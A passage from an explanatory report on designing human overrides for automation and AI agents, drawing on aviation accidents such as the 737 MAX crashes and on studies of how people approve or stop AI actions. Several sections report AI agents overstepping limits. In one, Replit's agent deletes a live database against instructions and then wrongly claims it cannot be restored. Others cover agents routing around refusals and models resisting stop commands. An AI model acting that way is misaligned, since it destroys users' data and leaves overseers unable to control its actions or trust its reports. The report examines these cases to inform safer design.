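Under HF-05, the system looks for better strategies when the situation is complex but nothing has failed. A busy person may fixate on one solution and stop considering others, which EASA calls cognitive tunnelling. The system predicts the outcome of the user's actions and compares it with alternatives, using measures such as time, workload and distance flown. It then proposes an alternative and gives its reasons.

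The user can accept or reject the proposal. EASA requires the system to "process and act upon" a rejection but doesn't specify how. At a minimum, the system should cancel any steps it has prepared, confirm the cancellation, and start supporting the plan the user prefers, for example by calculating fuel for the user's chosen route instead of the rejected one.

The designer also has to decide when the system may repeat a proposal. Suppose a user has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting a bad proposal each time it appears. If it appears five times, the chance that the user accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Because repetition can overturn a correct rejection, the system should repeat a rejected proposal only if the facts have changed or the user's plan has become dangerous, and it should tell the user which.

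Knowing why the user rejected a proposal would help the system make better ones, as it did with the storm. But a user under pressure may have no time to explain, so the system should ask later or offer a few possible reasons that the user can ignore.

### When the user decides badly

In HF-07, the system checks the user's decisions, which reverses the usual roles. It applies when time is short, for example during takeoff, landing or an emergency. The system has to recognise that time is short, predict the outcome of the user's decision, find a better option and present it early enough for the user to carry it out.

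A decision can turn out badly even if it was sensible given what the person knew. EASA therefore says that the system should evaluate a decision by the information available to the user and the goals they had to balance. To do this, the system has to track what the user has seen. Proxima, for instance, checks for mismatches between its own information and what the pilot's displays show.

Such a mismatch is also the best thing to state in an alert. "Runway too short for this weight" gives the pilot a fact to check, while "poor decision" invites an argument at a critical moment.

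EASA also suggests detecting hurried decisions from stress in the user's voice. Proxima could also use eye movements, grip strength and sweat. These signals may show that a pilot is under strain, but the pilot can still make the right decision.

False alerts are likely to be common because most decisions by trained people are sound. Suppose one decision in 200 is poor, and the system detects 90% of the poor ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 498, so about one alert in 12 would be right. Pilots would soon learn to ignore the alerts. If the system flagged only 0.1% of sound decisions, about four alerts in five would be right.

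Under HF-07, designers should build the system to alert and assist the user. HF-07 does not authorize the system to block the user's decision, and a system with error rates like these should not be allowed to do so.

### Moving a task during the operation

HF-09 requires that the system be able to change how tasks are allocated, accept a change from the user, or both. EASA distinguishes large adjustments, such as having the system handle the radio for the rest of the flight, from small ones, such as asking it to run one check while the pilot is talking. Airlines today divide such work between a pilot who flies and a pilot who monitors. With an AI system, developers will define much of this division before the aircraft enters service.

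Human pilots hand over the controls with a short spoken exchange, so that both know who is flying. A collaborative system needs an equivalent for every task in its scheme:

1. The user or the system proposes the transfer.
2. The receiver accepts, and the system checks that the receiver has the information the task requires.
3. The display shows the new owner, and the previous owner stops.

If nobody answers, the task should normally stay with whoever is doing it, unless the user is unable to answer. Proxima, for example, is meant to detect an incapacitated pilot, and it would then have to take over without consent. Nobody would be supervising Proxima, so the designer couldn't count on anyone to override it.

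EASA allows the system to start a transfer but says both parties must stay informed enough to react to it. A system that takes work away from a busy pilot without asking may reduce the workload, but the pilot then has to find out what has changed. It is safer for the system to offer and the pilot to accept, at least while the pilot can respond.

### Leaving the throttles alone and still being able to override them

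In EASA's main example of shared work, the pilot and the system fly a descent together. The system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. EASA writes that the pilot "does not interfere" with the throttles, and that a task can never belong to both at once. But the user of a level 2B system must also be able to intervene in every action, including moving the throttles.

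The instruction not to interfere makes more sense as a rule for normal work than as an absolute ban, because with an absolute ban the system would fail EASA's own test for level 2. Under such a rule, the pilot doesn't make small corrections to the throttles while the system is using them, but can take them over completely, so intervening also reallocates control of the throttles to the pilot.

The design has to make that reallocation complete. In July 2013, the pilot of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco, pulled the thrust levers back to idle after the automation began to add power. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, this put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled speed, but the crew believed it still did. The aircraft slowed to about 30 knots below its target speed and hit a seawall short of the runway,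 and three passengers died.

The pilot's override worked, but it left nobody in charge of the aircraft's speed. In EASA's example, a pilot who moves the throttles should therefore get full control of speed, including the airbrakes, and the system should announce that it has stopped controlling it. The system should resume control only when the pilot hands it back. Training also matters, because a pilot who has learned only "don't interfere" may hesitate when the system is wrong.

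### Experiments on who divides the work

Researchers distinguish *adaptable* automation, in which the user changes the division of tasks, from *adaptive* automation, in which the system does. Experiments have compared each type to a fixed division, though not with EASA's two levels in mind.

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people complete three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation watched the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. In one group, the computer gave everyone the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, it gave the task only to people who had been monitoring badly. In the remaining groups, the task stayed automated.

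All the groups missed many failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then did the task manually for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than those that didn't. The manual work helped even when it was assigned by a timetable rather than by a system that judged the user's performance. A cooperative design could therefore achieve the same benefit with a predefined pattern that regularly gives the user some of the work.

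*A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and Wastell, 2012) tested whether the person or the system should change the level of automation. Thirty-six people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process and then ran it for four hours, partly in loud noise. One group set the level themselves. For the others, the system changed it in response to either events or the person's performance.

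No group clearly performed better, but the people who controlled the automation themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. With about a dozen people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance, but its results give no reason to let the system decide on its own.

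*Collaborative Gym* (Shao et al., 2024), a more recent study of software agents, let people and AI agents work on the same task at the same time, with either side free to act or send a message. Users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for analysing tables and 66% for writing about related research. These results show that involving the user helps, but not whether it helps to change the division of tasks during the work, because the study had no collaborative version with a fixed division.

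The naval study by van Tuijn and colleagues suggests that a single division of work between operator and system may not suit a whole decision. Two naval experts tried two interfaces in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. In one, the operator chose among tasks the system proposed, and in the other, the system generated and carried out tasks to meet the operator's goals. Neither was better in every situation. The researchers then combined the two so that the system gathered and interpreted information largely alone while the operator kept control of critical actions. Two more experts evaluated this version, and the results favoured different levels of automation for different steps. These results can guide a design, but the opinions of four experts can't show that it is safer. The researchers also list mode confusion as a disadvantage, since operators may lose track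 of which actions still need them.

### Is the system a teammate?

EASA writes that AI systems "will soon become teammates". Some researchers think the word "teammate" helps designers. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) used it in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* to work out what automation lacks. People who work together can predict one another, redirect one another and notice when they no longer share an understanding of the situation. A designer can turn each of these abilities into a requirement, much as EASA does in HF-03 and HF-09.

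Others think the word "teammate" misleads. In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Groom and Nass argued that robots lack qualities people rely on in a teammate, such as a humanlike understanding of others. Shneiderman prefers to think of such machines as powerful tools that people operate, because talk of teammates leads designers to imitate people instead of giving users better control.

Calling the system a "teammate" could also affect how people use an override. They may hesitate to overrule a "colleague" who speaks fluently and gives reasons, or assume that it will notice what a human colleague would. EASA seems aware of this problem. To avoid personifying machines, it says they have a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, and it requires developers to prevent over-reliance and attachment. But it also lists trust among the possible benefits of natural speech. The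 requirements behind the word "teammate" are useful whether or not anyone uses it, and an interface can meet most of them without a name or a personality.

"Cooperation" and "collaboration" can cause confusion because other fields define them differently. In research on learning, Dillenbourg (1999) described cooperation as splitting the work, doing the parts separately and combining the results, and collaboration as doing the work together. By that definition, EASA's pilot and system are cooperating when one manages attitude and the other speed. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people who cooperate must be committed to the joint activity and to supporting each other in it, which is more than EASA requires even for collaboration. In factories, a "collaborative" robot may simply be one that can safely share a workspace with people. A buyer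 who sees either word in a product description should therefore ask who can change the division of tasks, and when.

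## How to build an override that works

An override has to interrupt the system, leave it in a known state, and leave the person able to manage whatever comes next. How to do this depends on how much of the system the person is stopping.

### Five kinds of override

| Override | State the system must go to | What the person then has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one decision | The existing plan, without the rejected action | The problem that prompted the action |
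| Amend a decision | The person's version of the action | Checking that the system understood the change |
| Suspend one function | That function off until the person restores it, the rest still running | The function's work, and anything it has left out of place |
| Take over the whole task | No automatic commands, and no sudden movement of the controls | Everything, including any fault the system was masking |
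| Shut down | A safe resting state, with no automatic restart | Unfinished work, without the system's help |

A veto stops an action but doesn't remove the reason for it. If an air traffic controller cancels a turn proposed to separate two converging aircraft, the aircraft are still converging. A veto needs a duration, because a system that recalculates every few seconds from the same data will keep reaching the same decision.

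An amendment can go wrong when the machine applies it differently from how the person meant it. Inagaki describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilot wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had not switched the computer to the mode for angles, so the computer began a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a normal approach speed, that is roughly four times as steep as the pilot intended. The crew did not notice until the last second. A display that showed the resulting path against the terrain would have given them a better chance than one that repeated the number they had entered.

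An automatic function should be suspended when the person clearly acts against it. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally triggered the automatic go-around and tried to land anyway. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it. As he pushed the nose down, the autopilot treated the force as a disturbance and trimmed the aircraft to climb more strongly. The aircraft stalled and crashed. An autopilot that switches itself off under firm, sustained pressure, and announces that it has done so, avoids this conflict. The designer has to set the required force high enough that an accidental bump from a knee does not disconnect it.

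A person who takes over the whole task also takes over any problem the automation was compensating for. In 1985, a Boeing 747 near San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate but did not show how much it was correcting, and the pilots were watching their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled right and dived about 32,000 feet before he regained control.

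Waiting too long can also make a takeover useless. During a 1994 test flight at Toulouse, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 kept raising the nose to hold a climb rate it had calculated before the crew cut one engine to idle. The autopilot mode in use had no limit on how far the nose could rise. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the nose was more than 31 degrees up, and he could not recover the aircraft.

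Shutdown is the broadest override, but it works only if the system can stop in a safe state and stay off. Software often has a watchdog, a program that restarts anything that stops running. The watchdog may restart a system that someone stopped on purpose, unless the shutdown leaves a record that the watchdog checks.

Most systems need more than one kind of override. If the only control is a shutdown, people may put up with a faulty function to avoid losing the useful ones. Broad controls, such as a shutdown, must still work when the narrower ones have failed.

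### Hard limits and soft limits

Some designs restrict the person as well as the machine. An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely, and *envelope protection* is software that helps keep it there. The pilot can overpower a *soft limit* but not a *hard limit*, as with soft and hard protection in cars.

Airbus has used hard limits since the A320. In normal operation, a pilot cannot bank that aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity or pull it into a stall. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Its control wheel pushes back towards level once the bank passes about 35 degrees, and its control column gets heavier as the aircraft nears a stall, but the pilot can overpower both.

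The case for a hard limit is that it lets a frightened pilot pull as hard as possible without having to judge where the danger begins. When an A320 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The US accident report of 2010 noted that envelope protection let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but also found that the same software weakened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water.

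The argument for a soft limit is that exceeding it sometimes does less harm than staying within it. The 747 near San Francisco came out of its dive at about 5 g, twice the A320's hard limit of 2.5 g. The loads damaged the aircraft, but it landed safely. Under the A320's limit, the pilots would have needed more height to pull out. Supporters of hard limits can reply that envelope protection might have prevented the dive.

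A hard limit can also act wrongly when its data are wrong. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure angle of attack froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. *Angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls when this angle grows too large. The computers used the readings from the two frozen sensors because they agreed, and rejected the third, which was correct. They then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. According to the BFU's report, the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it and then had to keep holding the stick back. After exchanging messages with engineers on the ground, the crew switched off one of the units supplying the data, which removed the stall protection.

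The way past the limit, then, was a switch that had another purpose. A hard limit suits a boundary that nobody has good reason to cross and that the system can measure reliably, but the user still needs a direct and well-rehearsed way to remove it when the measurement is wrong. For a soft limit, designers need to check whether an ordinary user in a hurry can overcome the resistance.

Hard limits on the machine's own commands are much easier to justify. A limit on how far the Toulouse autopilot could raise the nose would not have restricted the pilots, who could still have raised it further by hand.

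### What the 737 MAX's automatic function did

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function without such a limit, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. FAA (2020), the US regulator's summary of its review, explains that the MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added the function, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct this.

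MCAS moved the *stabiliser*, the large horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots normally adjust, or *trim*, the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. The column moves the *elevator*, a smaller hinged surface behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves too far, the elevator can no longer counteract it.

The function worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It lowered the nose when the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger the function.

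Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again. That rule makes some sense when the angle really is too high, because the danger remains after the pilot has trimmed. But when the sensor was faulty, each correction by the pilot led to another wrong command.

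Each command also moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. If each command moves it 10 units and the pilot reverses 8, then after five rounds the stabiliser is 10 units out of place, as far as one uncorrected command would have moved it. In the terms of the first table, the trim switches gave pilots a veto that expired after five seconds.

### Three crews with the same fault

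Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, fitted one of its aircraft with a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. This sensor, on the left side, read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes the next two flights and a later one in Ethiopia.

The first crew countered several nose-down commands before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two *cutout switches* to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

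A different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew responded to each nose-down command with the trim switches. At one point they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people aboard died.

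Nine days later, the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure. If a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down trim, pilots were to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off on 10 March 2019, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain only partly reversed the first nose-down command. He fully reversed the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

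The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. That left the hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed rises and as the pilot pulls on the column. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the crash killed all 157 people aboard.

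The FAA later required tests of how much force it takes to turn the wheel, and Boeing showed that the system met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian aircraft was flying faster than that. A backup control can therefore pass its test and still be too hard to move when it is needed, because the emergency may push the aircraft outside the tested conditions.

### The response Boeing had assumed

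Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS fault as a *runaway stabiliser*, a failure they already trained for. That meant holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle, setting the cutout switches and trimming by hand. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it at once with their normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure if it continued, all without exceptional skill or strength.

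On that basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It checked the assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only the stabiliser's movement to deal with, without a shaking column or warnings about speed and altitude. The accident crews faced several problems from the same cause, and nothing showed them which mattered most.

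Boeing's assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and one crew did use the procedure and land, but only after several rounds, and the captain turned the motor back on to see what would happen. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The rule in force required that pilots be able to make an *initial* correction without exceptional skill or strength, which the trim switches allowed, but it did not cover a correction that pilots would have to repeat 20 times.

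Pilots also knew too little about MCAS. The magazine Flying reported that Boeing left out specific training on it because the company expected pilots to see an MCAS fault as ordinary runaway trim. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain the function before the first accident. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and describes a plan to play the function down. Boeing had meant every plane to have a working warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge.

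If an automatic function can move a major control by itself, the user needs to know that it exists, what triggers it and how to stop it. Otherwise the user has to discover the function while diagnosing a fault. Pilot training can reasonably leave out functions that cannot seriously disturb the flight, since an airliner has hundreds of functions and training time is short.

### What the redesign changed

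The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after more than 22 months of review.

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Using the trim switches reset MCAS, which could then act again | MCAS acts once, and not again until the angle of attack has returned to low |
| Repeated commands added up | Automatic trim stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column |
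| Some computer faults required a quick response from the pilots | The two flight computers check each other and shut down wrong trim commands |
| The sensor warning depended on an optional gauge | Every aircraft has the warning |
| No specific training on MCAS | Special training, and eight new or revised emergency procedures |

These changes follow a principle that the FAA applied to the whole stabiliser system. After any foreseeable failure, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The crew can still override the system, but the override is no longer the only protection against a crash when one sensor fails.

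Comparing two sensors does not show which is wrong, so MCAS stops when they disagree. This is acceptable because the MAX rarely flies in the conditions where it needs MCAS. A function that the aircraft needed all the time could not switch off this way. A third sensor would let the computers outvote one that failed, but two sensors can fail in the same way and outvote the good one, as happened on the Lufthansa A321.

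### Permission prompts and interruptions for software agents

Software agents can repeat most of these faults. Many of them ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which gives the user a veto. The prompt has to show what will happen so that the user can judge it, for example by listing the 212 files that a clean-up script will delete instead of only asking "Run the clean-up script?" The approval should also cover only the current version of the script, so if the agent edits it afterwards, it should ask again.

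Many prompts offer an "always allow" option, which turns one approval into a standing permission. Permission to use a version-control program, for example, may cover both reading a project's history and overwriting a colleague's work. Narrow permissions that expire are safer, but they require more prompts, which can overload the user.

Designers need to handle refusals as carefully as approvals. If the user rejects a command to delete a folder, the agent may still delete it by writing a short program. To the user, this repeats the MCAS fault, in which the system renewed an action that a person had just stopped. A refusal should therefore rule out the result as well as the particular command, and the software around the agent should block other routes to that result where it can.

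Interrupting an agent in mid-task is harder than it looks. A stop button may halt the language model while a program it started keeps running. A complete stop has to do the following:

1. Block any new action.
2. Give running programs a few seconds to finish what they are writing, then end them by force.
3. Cancel queued jobs and any other agents that this one has started.
4. Withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys.
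5. Show the user what the agent finished, what it did not start, and what is uncertain.

The items whose outcome is uncertain matter most. If the agent sent a payment request just before the stop, the payment may or may not have gone through, and sending the request again could pay the supplier twice. The agent can avoid this by giving each request a unique number and keeping that number if it resends the request, so that the payment service can detect the duplicate.

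Stopping an agent can leave its work half-finished, much as switching off an aircraft's automatic trim can leave the stabiliser out of trim. If a user stops an agent after it has converted 400 of 1,000 customer records to a new format, the old program and the new one may both be unable to read the whole set. Databases solve this with *transactions*, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. Where a transaction is impossible, the agent should log each completed step so that a person can finish the job or reverse it.

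### Sandboxes, undo and actions that nobody can undo

A *sandbox* is a closed environment that contains only the files and connections an agent needs. It is a hard limit on the machine, and it lengthens the intervention window because mistakes stay inside until someone releases the results. But the agent can still cause damage outside the sandbox through any access it has been given. For example, if the sandbox contains the password to a live customer database, the agent can damage that database.

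An AI system must not be able to bypass the limits people set on it. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying out the agent, even though he had told it to make no changes. His instruction was only text for the model to follow, and the agent still had the access needed to delete the data. The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing an automatic separation between test and live databases.

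The agent's false report could have done as much harm as the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. Users need to see their recovery options in a place the agent does not write to.

Undo has limits that the user should know before relying on it. Version control restores files but not a database. A backup restores the database but also erases any changes other people have made since. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the agent makes its mistake at 3 p.m., restoring that backup erases 13 hours of orders. An undo button should therefore list what else it will reverse.

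Nobody can take back an email that someone has read or a password that strangers have copied. When an action can't be reversed, the designer can separate preparing it from carrying it out. The agent drafts the email or fills in the payment, and a simpler program, with credentials the agent lacks, sends it after a person agrees. Once the action has happened, the user can only compensate for it, for example with a correction or a refund, and the interface should not label this "undo".

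### When the override depends on the system complying

The MAX's cutout switches disconnected a motor, so they worked whatever the software was computing. A user who types "stop" to an agent relies on the same model whose decision they have just rejected. The model may misread the message, lose track of it in a long task or carry on regardless. A system can work against an override without any wish to survive. The Nagoya autopilot had a target to reach, and it countered the pilot's force as it would have countered a gust of wind. An agent trained to finish tasks may similarly treat a restriction as another disturbance to counter.

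AI companies have begun to write down how their models should behave. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, covers the company's own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document should guide models from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

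The instruction to fail rather than work around a rule may matter more in daily use than the instruction about shutdown, because many users will set a limit that keeps an agent from finishing a task, while few will ever shut down a model that resists. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which its Claude models worked around such limits.

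A code of conduct sets a goal for training but does not prove that the trained model will meet it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control as a tracked risk, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A designer therefore needs a stop that works without the model's cooperation, such as using a separate computer that the model cannot reach to end its process and revoke its keys.

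An abrupt stop can do damage of its own, but a model that decides for itself when it is safe to stop also decides whether the override works. A fixed grace period that the model cannot extend gives it some time to finish safely without giving it that control. It is also sensible to let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless restart. This reasoning does not hold when the agent controls something dangerous, because an attacker could then do harm just by pressing stop.

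### A checklist for designers

| Check | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| The override holds until the person restores the function or the facts change | MCAS acted again five seconds after pilots corrected it |
| Repeated automatic actions cannot add up to more than the person can correct | MCAS moved the stabiliser a set amount each time |
| Stopping a function leaves the person the tools to repair what it did | The MAX's cutout switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim |
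| An ordinary user can work the control in the worst conditions that the fault can create | The Ethiopian first officer could not trim by hand |
| Users know about every function that can seriously disturb the operation | Boeing gave pilots no specific training on MCAS |
| Tests of the override include every alarm that the same fault would set off | Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the faulty sensor |
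| Firm pressure against an automatic control switches it off | The Nagoya autopilot fought the pilot |
| The display shows what a change will do | The Strasbourg crew entered an angle and got a rate of descent |
| The display shows how hard the automation is working | The 747 rolled over when the captain disconnected the autopilot |
| The user can quickly remove a hard limit that rests on bad data | The Lufthansa crew exchanged messages with the ground before switching off a data unit |
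| The user can see when a control has stopped working | The Munich crew pressed a go-around button that no longer did anything |
| Limits on an agent hold even if the model ignores its instructions | Replit's agent could delete a database that it had orders not to change |
| The user can check the recovery options without relying on the agent | The same agent wrote that nobody could restore the data |

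## How to test whether people override when they should

Even a well-built override prevents harm only if people use it on the right decisions. Many experiments are relevant to whether people do this, but few tested an override directly. In some experiments, an AI system gave advice and the person then decided. In others, a machine acted by itself and the person had to notice a problem or take over. Taking bad advice and failing to stop a bad action are different mistakes, so the share of errors people catch in one kind of experiment may not hold for the other.

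### Experiments in which the machine acts

Much of the older evidence on automatic action comes from 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled in 2014. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results from worst to best, and calculated how well the two orders matched on a scale from −1 to +1. The averages showed the trade-off described earlier, with more automation tending to accompany better routine work (+0.51) but worse work by hand after the automation had broken down (−0.34). In the experiments where the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90.

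These figures show how consistently performance fell, but they don't measure the size of the drop. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and most of the 18 used students. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than one wrong decision by a system that otherwise seems to work. The results give good reason to expect trouble with oversight, but a designer can't use them to estimate how often a particular user will miss an error.

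Jamieson and Skraaning, whose nuclear plant study cast doubt on the trade-off, would rather build knowledge from studies of complex work itself. In practice, this means testing each system with the people who will use it.

Automating the selection of actions may make people less alert because it leaves them without a decision to make. In one experiment on weapon release, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target, and under partial automation the pilot still decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

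### Experiments in which the AI system advises

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In most of them, a person saw an AI system's suggestion and then made the final decision. On average, the person and the AI system together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, although they usually did better than the person alone.

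The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. A likely reason is that people who know more than the system can tell when it is wrong, while people who know less than the system often replace a good answer with a worse one. Replacing a good answer this way is equivalent to a needless override in a setting where the system only gives advice. All these experiments predate current models, and as models improve, people will more often know less than the system.

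Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) build on these results in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*. They would let AI systems act alone on simple, low-risk tasks but keep people involved in high-risk work, even where the AI system is better on average, because people may catch rare errors with serious consequences. A test has to include such errors to show whether people catch them, because an average over ordinary cases cannot show this.

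### Doctors and unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an override. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors then saw recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's, and could change their decisions. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

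Finally, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were giving it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if asking for a senior colleague's opinion counts as a stop.

The 83% is probably higher than the same doctors would achieve on a real ward. They had no time limit and answered a question about every dose, so they never had to notice on their own, while treating another patient, that a pump was delivering the wrong amount. The unsafe doses were also extreme and made up a third of all doses.

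The 29% is also hard to interpret. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The doctors' own first choices varied widely for the same patient, so some refusals of "safe" doses may have been reasonable. But if both rates held on a ward where one dose in 100 was unsafe, only about one in 36 of the doses doctors stopped would be unsafe, and the hospital would probably switch the machine off or tell doctors to stop interfering.

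### What users of coding agents do

Newer and much more plentiful evidence comes from software agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

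The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve most of them.

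In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before it starts work. This suggests they read plans more carefully but doesn't prove it, because most prompts are for harmless commands and a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

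Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but nobody counted how many of the agent's actions were wrong, so we can't tell from the data whether experienced users catch more errors. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. Many interruptions also correct nothing. In 17% of all interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough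 help.

### What carries over from advice to action

Advice and approval prompts show a person a decision and wait for a response. Experiments with them can test whether people recognise a bad decision when they look at it, but not whether they would have looked without being prompted. The share of bad decisions that people catch in an advice experiment is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what the same people would catch if the system made the same decisions automatically. The limit is lower if the system also acts quickly, because some people will respond too late, as many drivers do.

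The exception is a prompt that appears so often that people answer without reading it. A user who watches an agent and steps in occasionally might catch more mistakes than one who clicks "approve" 200 times. The Anthropic figures are consistent with this, but none of them comes from an experiment that compared the two directly.

Needless overrides probably become rarer when the machine acts by itself. The doctors had to accept or reject every dose, and rejecting one took no more effort than accepting it. On a ward, a doctor who is mildly unsure about an automatic dose can let it continue by doing nothing. A designer should therefore expect both rates to change, and can't correct for the change with arithmetic.

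### A test with known wrong decisions

To measure how often users of a particular system catch its errors, the designer has to show them errors and count how many they catch. The test should measure missed overrides, needless overrides and delay together, since a user can easily improve one by making another worse, for example by overriding every decision to avoid missing an error.

1. Collect wrong decisions that the system has made or could plausibly make. Ask experts who don't work on the system to confirm that each is wrong. Include some errors that come from faulty data which the user would also see.
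2. Recruit people who will really use the system, and give them their normal workload, including their other tasks. Test some of them late in a shift.
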